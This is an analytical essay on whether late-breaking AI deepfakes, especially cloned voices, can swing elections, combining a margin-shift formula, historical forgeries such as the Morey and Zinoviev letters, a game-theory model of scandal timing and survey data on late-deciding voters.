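# Forecasting the electoral impact of late AI-generated fabrications

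## The question and the arithmetic behind it

False stories about candidates have long been part of elections. Those that break in the last days of a campaign are harder to counter, because the target, the press and fact-checkers have little time to respond before people vote. Artificial intelligence has made it much easier to produce one persuasive kind of false story, a recording in which a candidate seems to say something damaging that the candidate never said.

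People worry about a scenario like this one. Two days before the vote, a convincing recording of a candidate appears online. The candidate denies that it is genuine, but specialists need time to examine it. Meanwhile people vote, some without having heard the denial and others unsure whom to believe. The candidate loses by a fraction of a percentage point. Did the recording decide the election?

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), an early and influential account of this danger, the American law professors Chesney and Citron described the eve of an election as a "decisional chokepoint", a narrow window in which people make a choice they cannot take back. A fake released in that window can have enough time to circulate but leave its victim too little time to debunk it. They thought well-executed and well-timed attacks of this kind were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Brad Smith, the president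 of Microsoft, told a US Senate hearing that the most perilous moment would come 48 hours before the election (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). He cited Slovakia, where a fake audio recording surfaced in 2023 during a 48-hour moratorium on comment by politicians and the media (Schneier on Security, *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, 2023).

The worry is still current. Days before the American midterms of November 2026, WGAU's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported on videos that misused real people's names and photographs to malign two Democratic Senate candidates. Of the 54 experts surveyed for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 78% named election interference by deepfake video as the most urgent political risk. That figure measures concern, not how often such a video would change a result, and "interference"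 also covers a good deal that would not change one.

### What a deepfake is and what one costs

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip, made or altered by AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. People first used the term for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces inserted. Making one used to take some work. Chesney and Citron recount how a New York Times reporter put his face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He needed 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic.

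A short recording is now enough to copy a voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent voice-cloning program from the American company Zyphra. One neural network condenses a short recording of a person into 192 numbers that characterise the voice. The reference recordings used in training lasted between one and sixty seconds. A second network takes those numbers and a typed script and predicts a sequence of sound codes, fifteen sets for each second of speech, which a decoder turns into audio. The program runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Zyphra has released its weights, the trained numerical values that make up the model, so anyone can download it and run it in private.

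Voice cloning is spreading to video generators. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a way to add it to a program that generates video with sound. The method requires one extra layer in the network, fairly short further training and a brief recording of the voice to copy.

Listeners have trouble telling cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial tool to clone 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each, then played clones and human recordings to 50 people. The clones could sound as real as the humans. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, where guessing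 would give 50%. Both results need care when applied to politics. Lavan and colleagues used strangers reading set sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both the human and the cloned recordings. Voters know a president's voice better than a stranger's, which may make a clone easier to detect, but a bad telephone line hides many flaws.

In the best-known American case, thousands of voters received an automated call imitating President Joe Biden's voice in January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary. Ramer (2024) reported that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid a New Orleans street magician $150 to create the message. The magician told NBC News that the audio had cost $1 and taken less than 20 minutes to make (report reproduced in the AI Incident Database).

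Price has hardly been an obstacle since. Consumer Reports found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) that four of six popular services failed to take basic steps against cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami reported that one of the six charged $5 for a custom clone, another charged $1 and the rest charged nothing. One service required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Software that runs on the user's own phone lacks even that check, because no company controls its use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, describes many such tools as free or cheap, and usable anonymously and without technical skill. Ordinary criminals use voice cloning too. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) relays an FBI warning about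 fraudsters who imitate candidates.

The supply of fakes is no longer much of a limit, but finding an audience for them is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traditional campaign persuasion costs about $100 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting the message in front of people. A fake that strangers share for free avoids some of that cost, but its maker can't control whether they share it or with whom.

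### Four premises

The argument that a late fake can change the winner of an election needs four things to be true at once:

1. Enough votes are still open when the fake appears.
2. The fake reaches the people who have yet to vote, before they vote.
3. It changes what some of those people do.
4. The net change is larger than the target's lead.

A fake released a week before the election has longer to spread while more votes are still open, but the target also has a week to reply. Releasing it on the last evening leaves almost no time for either a reply or circulation. The 48-hour window that Smith singled out is a guess at the best compromise, which would be different in a country where most people vote by post weeks ahead.

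Time matters to the third premise because fakes take time to check, and some are harder to check than others. In 2018 someone altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron give several reasons why the damage stayed limited. The first is that the real picture, in which she tears up a shooting target, was already circulating widely. Anyone could compare the two. An invented recording of a private phone call has no original to compare it with, so the target has to prove that the conversation never happened.

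Most public discussion focuses on the third premise, especially how realistic fakes have become. Campaigns and fact-checkers can do least about the fourth, because it depends on how close the contest was to begin with.

### The formula

The premises translate into a short calculation. Let D be the margin shift, the number of percentage points by which the fake changes the gap between its target and the main rival. Then

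D = (1 − e) × r × t × (2s + a)

with the result multiplied by 100 to turn a fraction into points. The symbols are these, with made-up values for an example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of all votes already cast when the fake appears | 0.5 |
| r | Reach: share of people yet to vote who meet the fake before they vote | 0.4 |
| t | Share of those reached who would have backed the target | 0.5 |
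| s | Share of those supporters who switch to the main rival | 0.02 |
| a | Share of those supporters who abstain or choose a minor candidate | 0.02 |

In a hypothetical contest with a million voters, half have already voted when the fake appears, leaving 500,000. The fake reaches 200,000 of them, including 100,000 who would have backed the target. Of those 100,000, 2% (2,000 people) switch to the rival and another 2,000 stay home. The target loses 4,000 votes and the rival gains 2,000, so the margin shifts by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 points.

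The factor of two in front of s is there because a supporter who switches to the rival takes one vote from the target and gives one to the rival. If the target leads by ten votes, one switch cuts the lead to eight, while one abstention cuts it to nine. A vote for a minor candidate has the same effect on the gap as an abstention, so a covers both. Abstentions also reduce the total number of votes, which changes the percentages slightly, but the winner depends on the counts.

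Now let L be the lead, the gap by which the target would have beaten the main rival without the fake. The fake costs the target the election only if

0 < L < D

In the example, a target who would have won by 0.5 points loses by 0.1. One who would have won by 0.7 points still wins by 0.1, so the fake cuts the margin by 6,000 votes without changing who takes office. A target with a negative L would have lost without the fake. L has to be the lead in the contest that decides the office, so for an American president it means the lead in particular states, not in the national vote.

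Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them keeps the product small. If three-quarters of people have already voted, the shift in the example drops from 0.6 points to 0.3. To overturn a two-point lead with the other values unchanged, more than 6.6% of the supporters who encountered the fake would have to switch and another 6.6% would have to stay at home, over three times the rates in the example. Once the polls close, e equals 1 and D is zero, because a new fake can no longer change how anyone voted. At the hearing where Smith spoke, Senator Mark Warner warned that the 48 hours after the polls close could matter as much as the 48 before, which may be true of public trust in the result.

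The share t deserves more attention than it usually gets, because people pass on material that suits them, and a fake about a candidate may therefore circulate mainly among voters who already dislike that candidate. These voters may be numerous and loud in their outrage, but the target has no votes to lose among them. If only one in ten of the people reached had been a supporter, the same reach and the same rates of switching would give a shift of 0.12 points. Undecided voters count in t if they would have ended up voting for the target. Nobody can know this for an individual, but surveys can estimate it for a group.

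Both s and a are net figures, and either can be negative. A fake that looks like a dirty trick may anger some of the target's supporters into voting when they would otherwise have stayed at home, and a is negative if they outnumber the supporters it keeps at home. The fake may also win over a few people who had meant to vote for the rival, and s is negative if they outnumber those who switch to the rival. If s and a are both −0.01, the target in the example gains 0.3 points, which is enough to turn a 0.2-point loss into a win. The fake would then have decided the election in favor of the candidate it was meant to hurt. The formula leaves out people who vote for the rival because of the fake and would otherwise not have voted. Each of them adds one vote to the gap, so a forecast should include them alongside a where there is evidence of this effect.

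Even with good data, nobody can observe L after an election. The official result shows only the margin, which equals D − L if the target lost. A defeat by 0.3 points could mean that the target would have won by 0.3 and the fake moved the gap by 0.6, or that the target would have lost by 0.3 anyway and the fake did nothing. A narrow loss after a late fake is therefore not evidence that the fake decided the election. Showing that it did requires a separate estimate of D that exceeds the margin of defeat.

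### Seen, persuaded, decisive

Accounts of election fakes often conflate three claims: that people saw the fake, that it shifted opinion, and that it changed who won. In the formula, the first claim concerns r, the second concerns s and a, and the third depends on every term, including L.

Claims about exposure are the easiest to make, and the numbers can be very large. At the same hearing, Warner recalled that Russian campaigns around the 2016 election had generated "hundreds of millions of online impressions". An impression is one display of an item on one screen. One person can account for dozens, and the total includes displays to people who could not vote or had no intention of changing their vote. Small audiences are also common, and *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the deepfakes it traced reached few people.

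Estimating persuasion requires a different kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video or received an argument for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, from a video of a teacher or a conversation with a chatbot. Both versions of the argument raised support by about 13 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the researchers had ensured that everyone in those two groups received the message. A little over half of the effect remained five weeks later. A fake released two days before a vote would have less time to wear off. But the experiment measured views on a policy, and a supporter who thinks somewhat less of a candidate may still vote for that candidate.

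The New Hampshire robocall shows how easily the last two claims get confused. In an interview carried by Fortune (2024), Kramer disputed that his call had suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden had won the primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate. That margin shows that the call did not change the winner, because L was far larger than any shift the call could plausibly have caused. It doesn't show whether some people who answered the call then stayed home. Finding that out would require comparing turnout among voters who received the call with turnout among similar voters who did not.

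## What counts as a late-breaking fabrication

A late-breaking fabrication is an invented claim or recording about a candidate that its maker presents as real and releases too close to the vote for anyone to examine it fully first. Where people choose a government by voting for a party, a fabrication about the party or its leader also counts. No fixed number of days makes a fabrication late, because journalists may expose a doctored photograph within an hour, while historians can spend decades examining an alleged intelligence document.

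### Boundary cases

The definition excludes true disclosures, so it is narrower than the American term "October surprise," which covers any event shortly before an election that might move votes. For example, eleven days before the 2016 presidential election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Democrats were furious about the timing, but the letter was authentic, so it does not count as a fabrication.

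The Murchison letter of 1888 is harder to classify. According to History News Network's *Dirty Campaign Trick*, a California Republican named George Osgoodby posed as a British expatriate called Charles Murchison and wrote to the British ambassador to ask which presidential candidate would be better for England. The ambassador recommended the Democrat, Grover Cleveland. Republicans published the reply two weeks before the vote, and Cleveland lost New York and the presidency. The request was fake, but the case belongs with the true disclosures because the reply was genuine and the ambassador could not disown it.

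Some leaks mix real and forged files. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the second round of the French presidential election, hackers released about nine gigabytes of files, many taken from the accounts of Emmanuel Macron's campaign staff. Minutes before a legal ban on campaigning began at midnight, Macron's team issued a statement warning that the hackers had put forgeries among the authentic documents. The electoral commission asked news organisations not to report the contents. The campaign's digital chief later said that his staff had planted false information for the hackers to find, so some of the fakes may have been the campaign's own. Nobody could sort that many files in a weekend. The forged accusations were fabrications and the authentic emails were disclosures, but voters encountered them together, and the real files made the forged ones easier to believe. By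 contrast, the forged papers about an offshore account in Macron's name that an anonymous user had posted on 3 May were simply a fabrication. Macron won by 66% to 34%, so neither release came close to changing the result.

Satire falls outside the definition because the satirist expects the audience to know it is invented. But a stranger who reposts a satirical clip as genuine has released a fabrication, whatever the satirist intended. AI-made attack ads, a feature of the 2026 midterms, also fall outside the definition if viewers can plainly see the label. A small or ambiguous label may not be enough, as one of the forgeries below illustrates.

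Hoaxes about voting procedure, such as a false election date or a false report that a polling station has closed, don't have to involve a candidate. Election officials can correct them authoritatively, but nobody has the same authority over what a politician said in private. The New Hampshire robocall's message was procedural, since it told Democrats to save their votes for November, but it counts as a fabrication here because it attributed invented words to a candidate.

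### Fake scandals and fake withdrawals

A fake scandal is meant to lower people's opinion of the candidate. A fake withdrawal makes the candidate appear to quit the race or endorse someone else, so supporters conclude that their vote would be wasted, even though they like the candidate as much as ever.

In the formula, a fake withdrawal works mainly through abstentions and votes for minor candidates (a), which count half as much as switches to the main rival. But a very high share of the people who believe the announcement could act on it, since nobody has a reason to vote for a candidate who has left the race, while a fake scandal has to overcome loyalty as well as disbelief. A candidate can refute a fake withdrawal by appearing live on television, so it should work best in the last hours before the vote or on election day.

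False news of a withdrawal can also matter when its target has no hope of winning. On the night of the Iowa Republican caucuses in February 2016, Senator Ted Cruz's staff told supporters that Ben Carson was about to suspend his campaign and asked them to tell Carson's voters. CNN had reported only that Carson was going home to Florida before resuming his campaign, so the message was more a distortion than an invention. Carson stayed in the race, and Cruz apologized. Cruz beat Donald Trump by about 6,200 votes, and Carson received about 17,400. To have decided the contest, the message must have moved more than a quarter of Carson's would-be voters to Cruz, which is a lot for a rumor that circulated for a few hours.

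### Four forgeries before AI

Forgers managed without AI for a long time. The table gives the timing and the result for four of the best-known cases.

| Forgery | First published | How the target fared |
|---|---|---|
| Roorback hoax, 1844 | More than two months before the vote | James K. Polk won by 1.4 points nationally and 1 point in New York |
| Morey letter, 1880 | 12 days before | James A. Garfield won by 0.1 points nationally and 1.9 in New York |
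| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | 4 days before | Labour lost to the Conservatives, 33% to 47% |
| Tydings photograph, 1950 | Last days of the campaign | Millard Tydings lost by 7 points |

In August 1844 the *Ithaca Chronicle*, a New York newspaper that supported the Whig party, printed a supposed extract from a travel book by a Baron Roorback. He described meeting some forty slaves whom James K. Polk, the Democratic candidate for president, had branded with his initials and sold. Other Whig newspapers copied the story. Democrats discovered that most of the passage came from a real book by the English geologist George Featherstonhaugh, and that someone had added the lines about Polk. Neither Roorback nor his book existed, and "roorback" became an American word for a campaign lie. Polk's biographer Walter Borneman suggests that the hoax backfired by reminding voters that the Whig candidate, Henry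 Clay, owned slaves too. It barely counts as late, because the *Chronicle* withdrew the story long before the vote.

The Morey letter exploited hostility to Chinese immigrants. The small New York newspaper *Truth* published it in October 1880, between the 20th and the 22nd (accounts differ). In the letter, Garfield, the Republican candidate, appeared to tell an H. L. Morey of Lynn, Massachusetts, that employers had the right to buy labor wherever it was cheapest. Democrats distributed half a million copies in less than a week, according to History News Network's *The Phony Document that Almost Cost a President His Election*. They pasted it on walls, gave it to schoolchildren and translated it for voters who did not read English.

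Garfield denied it privately at once but said nothing in public for several days. According to History News Network's *A Mere Mass of Error*, this was because candidates of the time thought it undignified to campaign for themselves, and because Garfield thought a member of his staff might have written the letter and signed it for him. He sent his secretary to search his files in Washington and waited to see a reproduction of the handwriting. His handwritten denial reached the newspapers on 26 October, often printed beside the forgery so that readers could compare the two. Republicans sent copies of the denial to California by special train. Detectives found no trace of Morey in Lynn, and nobody ever identified the forger.

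The National Park Service's *An 1880 "October Surprise"* concludes that the letter certainly harmed Garfield, especially on the west coast, but that its makers released it early enough for him to answer. Other sources disagree about how much harm it did. A dispatch from San Francisco three weeks after the election (Papers Past, *America*) blamed the letter for the loss of three northern states. *A Mere Mass of Error* names two, California and Nevada, and *The Phony Document* calls the effect on the outcome "hard to say".

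The *Daily Mail* published the Zinoviev letter on 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election. The letter, apparently from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow, urged British communists to agitate for the Labour government's treaties with the Soviet Union and to prepare for revolt in the armed forces. The Foreign Office, which had received a copy from the Secret Intelligence Service, released the text with a formal protest to the Soviet government, and this made the letter look official. Moscow immediately called it a forgery, but few British voters would have believed Moscow. In 1999 Gill Bennett, the Foreign Office's chief historian, searched the intelligence archives and concluded that the letter was almost certainly forged. Most historians doubt that it cost Labour the election. Labour won about a million more votes than in the previous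 year, partly because it contested more seats, and the Conservatives won chiefly because the Liberal vote collapsed. The letter may have hastened that collapse by frightening Liberals into voting Conservative.

In 1950, Senator Millard Tydings chaired the inquiry that rejected Joseph McCarthy's charges about communists in the State Department. In the closing days of Tydings's re-election campaign in Maryland that year, supporters of his Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler, sent out roughly half a million copies of a tabloid. One picture, made by joining two unrelated photographs, appeared to show Tydings listening closely to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. The caption called the picture a composite, but many readers must have missed the word or not understood it. Tydings lost. A Senate subcommittee condemned the campaign's methods the following year,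 but Butler kept his seat. Contemporaries credited McCarthy with the defeat. Later historians have given more weight to discontent with Maryland's Democrats, whose governor lost the same day by about 14 points, twice Tydings's deficit, though no such photograph was used against him.

### Did the Morey letter cost Garfield California?

Of the four, the Morey letter is the most likely to have changed a result, though only in one state. The American Presidency Project records 80,426 votes in California for the Democrat, Winfield Scott Hancock, and 80,282 for Garfield, a margin of 144. Californians voted for individual electors, and the top Democratic elector beat the top Republican by only 94 votes, or 0.06 percentage points. By that count, Garfield would have come first if 48 of Hancock's voters had chosen him instead.

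By the formula, even a very small net effect against Garfield would have been enough to account for the margin. Voting was on a single day, so e was zero. If the letter reached 80% of voters, and half of them would otherwise have supported Garfield, it needed to switch only about one in 1,400 of those supporters.

The letter probably hurt Garfield overall in California. Democrats sent thousands of copies to every town in the state. In 1879 Californians had voted by 154,638 to 883 against further Chinese immigration, so the letter attacked Garfield on an issue on which nearly all the state's voters agreed. California also moved against the national trend. In 1876 the Republican Rutherford Hayes carried it by 1.8 points while losing the national popular vote by 3, and in 1880 Garfield lost it while narrowly winning the national vote. On the same day, California's Republican candidates for the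 House of Representatives together received 612 more votes than the Democrats, so Garfield's margin was slightly worse than theirs.

None of this isolates the letter's effect. Local candidates affect House races, and a third party took 9% in one district. California was also becoming competitive before the forgery. Geloso and Peng (2021), in *Postbellum Electoral Politics in California*, argue that Democrats had used anti-Chinese policies to win the state since the Civil War, and that Republicans copied them until the two parties' positions were almost identical by 1880. In their data, the average county-level gap between the parties fell from 20 points in 1872 to 12 in 1876. Some of the voters who thought Garfield was weak on immigration would have thought so without the letter.

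The letter probably lost him first place in California, but in a contest this close many other things could have done the same. About 500 Democrats crossed out the name of one of their electors, David Terry, who had killed a US senator in a duel. That was enough to give Garfield one of the state's six electoral votes.

The letter did not come close to costing Garfield the presidency. He won by 214 electoral votes to 155, and sweeping California and Nevada would have added only eight to his total. Hancock could have won by taking New York, whose 35 votes would have put him ahead by 190 to 179. But Garfield carried the state by 21,033 votes, or 1.9 points, even though the letter first appeared there and copies had circulated widely in New York City. The letter's effect also seems to have been limited in Colorado. News of it helped set off a riot in Denver in which a mob burned Chinese homes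 and killed a man, but Garfield still won the state by 5 points.

### When to release a fake

If twelve days gave Garfield time to answer, the forger might have done better to wait, but voters may ask why a story has come out so late. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2018) uses game theory to analyse this choice.

Their model has two players, an opposition group and a typical voter. The voter starts with some belief about how likely the candidate is to be unfit for office. At a random moment the opposition may obtain scandalous material, and it knows whether the scandal is real or fake. It can release the material at once, later or never. After the release, journalists and officials scrutinise the claim, and the voter gradually learns whether it is true. The opposition wants the voter to think as badly as possible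 of the candidate on election day.

An opposition with a real scandal has no reason to wait, since scrutiny will bear the story out, but one with a fake wants as little scrutiny as possible. In the only stable outcome, fakes come out later than real scandals on average, and voters trust a claim less the later it appears. Their trust falls just fast enough to cancel the benefit of avoiding scrutiny, so a faker does equally well at any release date that fakers use. If all fakes came out at the last moment and real scandals came out earlier, voters would believe every early story, and a faker would do better to release early. Conversely, if fakes and real scandals instead came out at the same times, voters would have no reason to trust early stories more, and a faker would gain by waiting.

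A version of the model makes this exact. Let λ be the rate at which scrutiny exposes fakes, T the date of the vote, t the date of release and m the voter's belief, on first hearing the claim, that the candidate is unfit. A fake escapes exposure until the vote with probability q = exp(−λ(T − t)), while a real scandal always survives. By Bayes's rule, a voter who has seen the claim survive believes it with probability m / (m + (1 − m)q). A faker is therefore indifferent about timing when

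q × m / (m + (1 − m)q) = m₀

where m₀ is the voter's belief on election day if no scandal has appeared. Gratton and colleagues illustrate the model with a voter who begins at 50%, scandals that arrive at an average rate of one per campaign, and scrutiny that takes half a campaign on average to expose a fake. With those values the equations give the following results.

| Point in the campaign at release | Belief on first hearing the claim | Chance that a fake is exposed before the vote | Belief on election day if the claim survives |
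|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 63% | 92% |
| 75% | 43% | 39% | 56% |
| 90% | 37% | 18% | 41% |
| Never | – | – | 34% |

In the model, no fakes appear in the first 46% of the campaign, because they would be too likely to be exposed. If a claim appears nine-tenths of the way through and is not exposed, the voter sees a 41% chance that the candidate is bad, compared with 50% at the start. Months without a scandal have made the candidate look better, and a late story only partly reverses that. It still leaves the candidate worse off than no story would, because some real scandals turn up late and voters cannot dismiss them all.

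Averaged over whether it is exposed or survives, a fake leaves the voter at 34% whenever the faker releases it, the same as if the faker had released nothing. Voters who reason this way can't be fooled on average, but they also discount real stories that surface late, which hurts the people releasing them. Anyone who fears that a last-minute fake will swing an election is therefore assuming that many voters don't discount late stories.

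Gratton and colleagues examined scandals involving US presidents who were seeking re-election between 1977 and 2008, dating each scandal by its first mention in the *Washington Post*. They coded a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed the wrongdoing and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. Real scandals were scattered across the presidential term, whereas most fake ones came in the last quarter before the election. There were only 15 scandals over the whole term, and a difference in timing at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time (p = 0.114). For the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks, the figure was 0.3%.

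The result offers modest support, since it rests on ten or fifteen cases and on the researchers' own judgement of each. "Fake" in their data also means that investigators found no wrongdoing, so it can include honest but mistaken accusations, which are very different from a forged letter or a cloned voice.

The assumptions matter more when the model is applied to deepfakes. The model assumes that voters know opponents time their releases and that they update their beliefs correctly. It also assumes that everyone hears the claim as soon as it comes out and later hears the results of scrutiny. Reach in the formula is therefore complete, which removes the strongest practical objection to releasing a fake on the last evening. A faker exposed after the vote suffers no penalty in the model. All voters also share one election day. Gratton and colleagues show that their results hold if the deadline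 is uncertain, but early voting gives different people different deadlines.

One result that carries over well is that the slower the scrutiny, the more often an opposition with a fake will use it, and the earlier in the campaign. An invented private conversation takes longer to check than a doctored photograph, so its maker can release it sooner.

### How the law defines "late"

Gratton and colleagues note that more than a third of countries ban campaigning for a day or more before an election, and some forbid any mention of a candidate's name. In India this election silence covers the 48 hours before polls close. The United States has no national equivalent, and in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966) the Supreme Court struck down a state law against election-day newspaper editorials.

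Where the law requires a campaign silence before an election, a fabrication can count as late even if it appears a day or two before people vote. If a forger posts one an hour before the silence starts, the target has only that hour to campaign against it, while anonymous accounts, many of them abroad, can go on sharing it. The rule also restrains newspapers and broadcasters that would otherwise report the accusation, as it did in France in 2017. Whether a silence helps or hurts the target therefore depends on where voters get their news and which of those outlets obey the rule.

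Laws against political deepfakes define "late" by counting back from election day. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. California chose 60 days the same year, then 120 in a 2024 law that a federal judge struck down in 2025. Michigan and South Korea use 90 days. In 2024 Minnesota tied part of its ban to the start of absentee voting, which is closer to when early voters cast their ballots. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, counted 71 new national rules and policies on false or harmful online content in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Their count excludes American state laws, but they found that recent national measures increasingly address deepfakes and election interference.

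These windows are far longer than the 48 hours that worried Brad Smith. Legislators limit the period partly so that courts will accept the restriction on speech, and its length doesn't show how long a fake takes to check. Thirty days would have covered both the Morey letter, which Garfield answered within a week, and the Zinoviev letter, which historians took 75 years to settle. Prosecution also usually comes after the vote, when a conviction cannot correct the result, and it requires identifying the maker, which nobody managed with the Morey letter.

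## Late deciders and votes not yet cast

A fake can change a vote only before the voter hands in or mails the ballot, and election officials count the returned ballots day by day. Many people settle on a candidate earlier and stop considering the others, which makes their votes harder to change. Researchers cannot observe when this happens, so they rely on surveys, which measure it poorly.

### Who counts as a late decider

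A late decider is someone who decides how to vote in the last days of the campaign. Academic studies often count decisions made in the last two weeks. Exit polls, which interview people as they leave polling stations and reach early voters separately, usually report decisions made in the last week or the last few days.

People who tell pollsters they are undecided differ from late deciders because many of them never vote. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Fortune reported the pollster Frank Luntz's view that Americans who were still truly undecided would probably back neither main candidate and might stay at home. People who had already made up their minds can also cause a gap between the final polls and the result. In an analysis of the 2012 race, YouGov cited research on American presidential elections from 1952 to 2008, in which the winner usually did slightly worse than the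 final polls suggested, mainly because some people who had said they would vote for the winner didn't vote.

A swing voter, someone either side could win over, may choose in July and never waver. A lifelong Democrat is not a swing voter, but may decide on the last evening whether to vote at all. In the formula, that decision affects a, the share of supporters who abstain.

Some people who say after an election that they decided late had named the same candidate all along and only later came to feel sure. Researchers found such a group in surveys from the 2008 American campaign by comparing what people said before the vote with what they remembered after it. A late fake could still unsettle these voters, but most of them are much less open to changing their vote than "decided in the last week" implies.

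The wording of the question adds to the problem. *When do voters make their decision?* (Norton 2007) examines the Australian Election Study, which asks people when they decided how they would "definitely" vote. At the four elections from 1996 to 2004, between 38% and 51% of voters said they decided after the election had been announced. Norton argued that the word "definitely" strongly affects those answers, since a person can lean firmly to one party for years and become definite in the polling booth.

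Surveys that interview the same people before and after the vote don't rely on voters remembering when they decided. Such surveys, covering 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017, indicate that between 17% and 29% of voters made their final choice in the last two months. Many surveys that rely on memory give figures that high for the last two weeks alone.

### How many people decide late

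After the 2016 American presidential election, a panel of polling experts examined why the polls had underestimated Donald Trump. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that about 13% of voters had decided in the final week, in line with past elections. Nationally, these voters chose Trump over Hillary Clinton by only 45% to 42%, but the margin was 50% to 39% in Michigan and 59% to 30% in Wisconsin.

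The Wisconsin figure shows how much late deciders can matter. If 13% of the state's voters decided in the final week, a 29-point gap among them added about 3.8 points to Trump's margin, and he won the state by 0.8. The figure doesn't show why they favored Trump. The Comey letter was recent news, but both campaigns also changed their strategies in Michigan and Wisconsin at the end.

In 2020 only about 5% of voters told exit pollsters that they had decided in the last week. A later review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that these voters were as likely to support Trump as Joe Biden. But in NPR's *Polls showed a tight race. What made a difference for Trump?* (2024), the Democratic pollster Margie Omero said that late deciders had favored Biden in 2020.

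Estimates of the share of voters who decided late in 2024 differ. Raw Story's *'Pretty amazing': CNN anchor floored by latest exit poll finding* reported the preliminary exit poll, in which 6% had decided in the last week. Cygnal's *2024 Election Post Mortem and Exit Poll* (2024), by a Republican polling firm, put the share at 9% and described these voters as mostly men without college degrees. According to NPR's *The polls underestimated Trump’s support — again. Here’s why* (2024), Trump won by 6 points among voters who decided in the last few days and by 12 among those who decided in the past week.

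Yet the final New York Times/Siena College poll, which Fortune also reported, had Kamala Harris ahead by 58% to 42% among people who had decided in the last few days. That poll covered seven battleground states, while the exit poll covered the whole country. A poll that finishes before the vote also misses everyone who decides after it. The main difficulty is probably that late deciders are only a few percent of any sample, so the split among them has a wide margin of error.

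In a survey by YouGov Blue, a firm that polls for Democratic groups, 17% of voters in the November 2026 midterms said they had decided in the final week (Political Wire, *Nearly One in Five Midterm Voters Decided Late*, 2026). A higher share than in presidential elections is plausible because voters know less about most congressional candidates, but differences between the surveys may explain much of the gap between 6% and 17%. On the eve of the vote, *Late deciders favor Republicans by 9-point margin in key Senate races* (Schroppe, 2026) described a poll in which Democrats led overall but recent deciders leaned Republican. Democrats then won control of the Senate.

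| American election | Share deciding in the last week | How they voted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13% | Trump ahead by 3 points |
| 2020 | About 5% | About even |
| 2024 | 6% (exit poll), 9% (Cygnal) | Trump ahead by 6 to 12 points |
| 2026 | 17% (YouGov Blue) | – |

These shares allow a rough test of the first premise. To shift the overall gap by one point, a fake that moved only people who decide in the last week would have to shift the gap among them by about 17 points if they made up 6% of voters, 8 points if they made up 13%, and 6 points if they made up 17%. Larger gaps do occur, as in Wisconsin, though one event is unlikely to account for a whole gap.

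Late deciding is more common in some other democracies. In a survey after Canada's 2004 federal election, more than 40% of voters said they had decided in the last week. Of those, 45% voted Liberal, compared with 31% of earlier deciders. One of the last published polls put the Liberals one point ahead of the Conservatives, but the Liberals won by 7 points and stayed in office. When 40% of voters decide that late, a 2.5-point change in the gap between two parties among them changes the overall gap by one point.

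In the 1960s, fewer than one in five Swedish voters told researchers that they had chosen a party during the campaign. Since the late 1990s, more than half have said so. Sweden has many parties, eight of which won seats in 2022, and this makes it easier to decide late without changing sides, because a voter can hesitate for weeks between two parties that would govern together. A fake that moved voters between these parties would change how many seats each won, but often not who governed.

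### Attentive, inattentive or loyal after all

How much a fake can sway late deciders depends on why they wait. Political scientists have offered three competing explanations: late deciders follow the campaign closely but remain torn, they pay little attention and choose almost at random, or they drift back to the party they usually support.

Brox and Giammo (2009), in *Late Deciders in U.S. Presidential Elections*, used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, 20% of respondents who voted said they had decided in the last two weeks. The share ranged from 15% in 2004 to 24% in 1992, with no rising trend.

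As a group, these voters looked much like other voters in age, education, income, political knowledge and use of the news media, but they were less attached to a party, less likely to care who won and less likely to rate one candidate far above the other. Brox and Giammo suspected that the group contained two kinds of people whose differences canceled out in the averages, so they split it by interest in the campaign.

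More than two-thirds of the late deciders in the vote analysis were in the low-interest group. They followed the news less, cared less about the result and saw less difference between the candidates. The high-interest late deciders followed the news more than early deciders and knew as much about politics, but they had weaker party ties and felt more evenly about the two candidates. So the attentive and inattentive accounts each describe some late deciders.

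Brox and Giammo then tried to predict each group's votes from party, issues, the economy, personal characteristics and campaign activity. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect), their model scored 0.68 for early deciders, 0.23 for high-interest late deciders and 0.18 for low-interest ones. The scores for late deciders roughly match an earlier finding, from the elections of 1972 to 1988, that their choices appeared nearly random.

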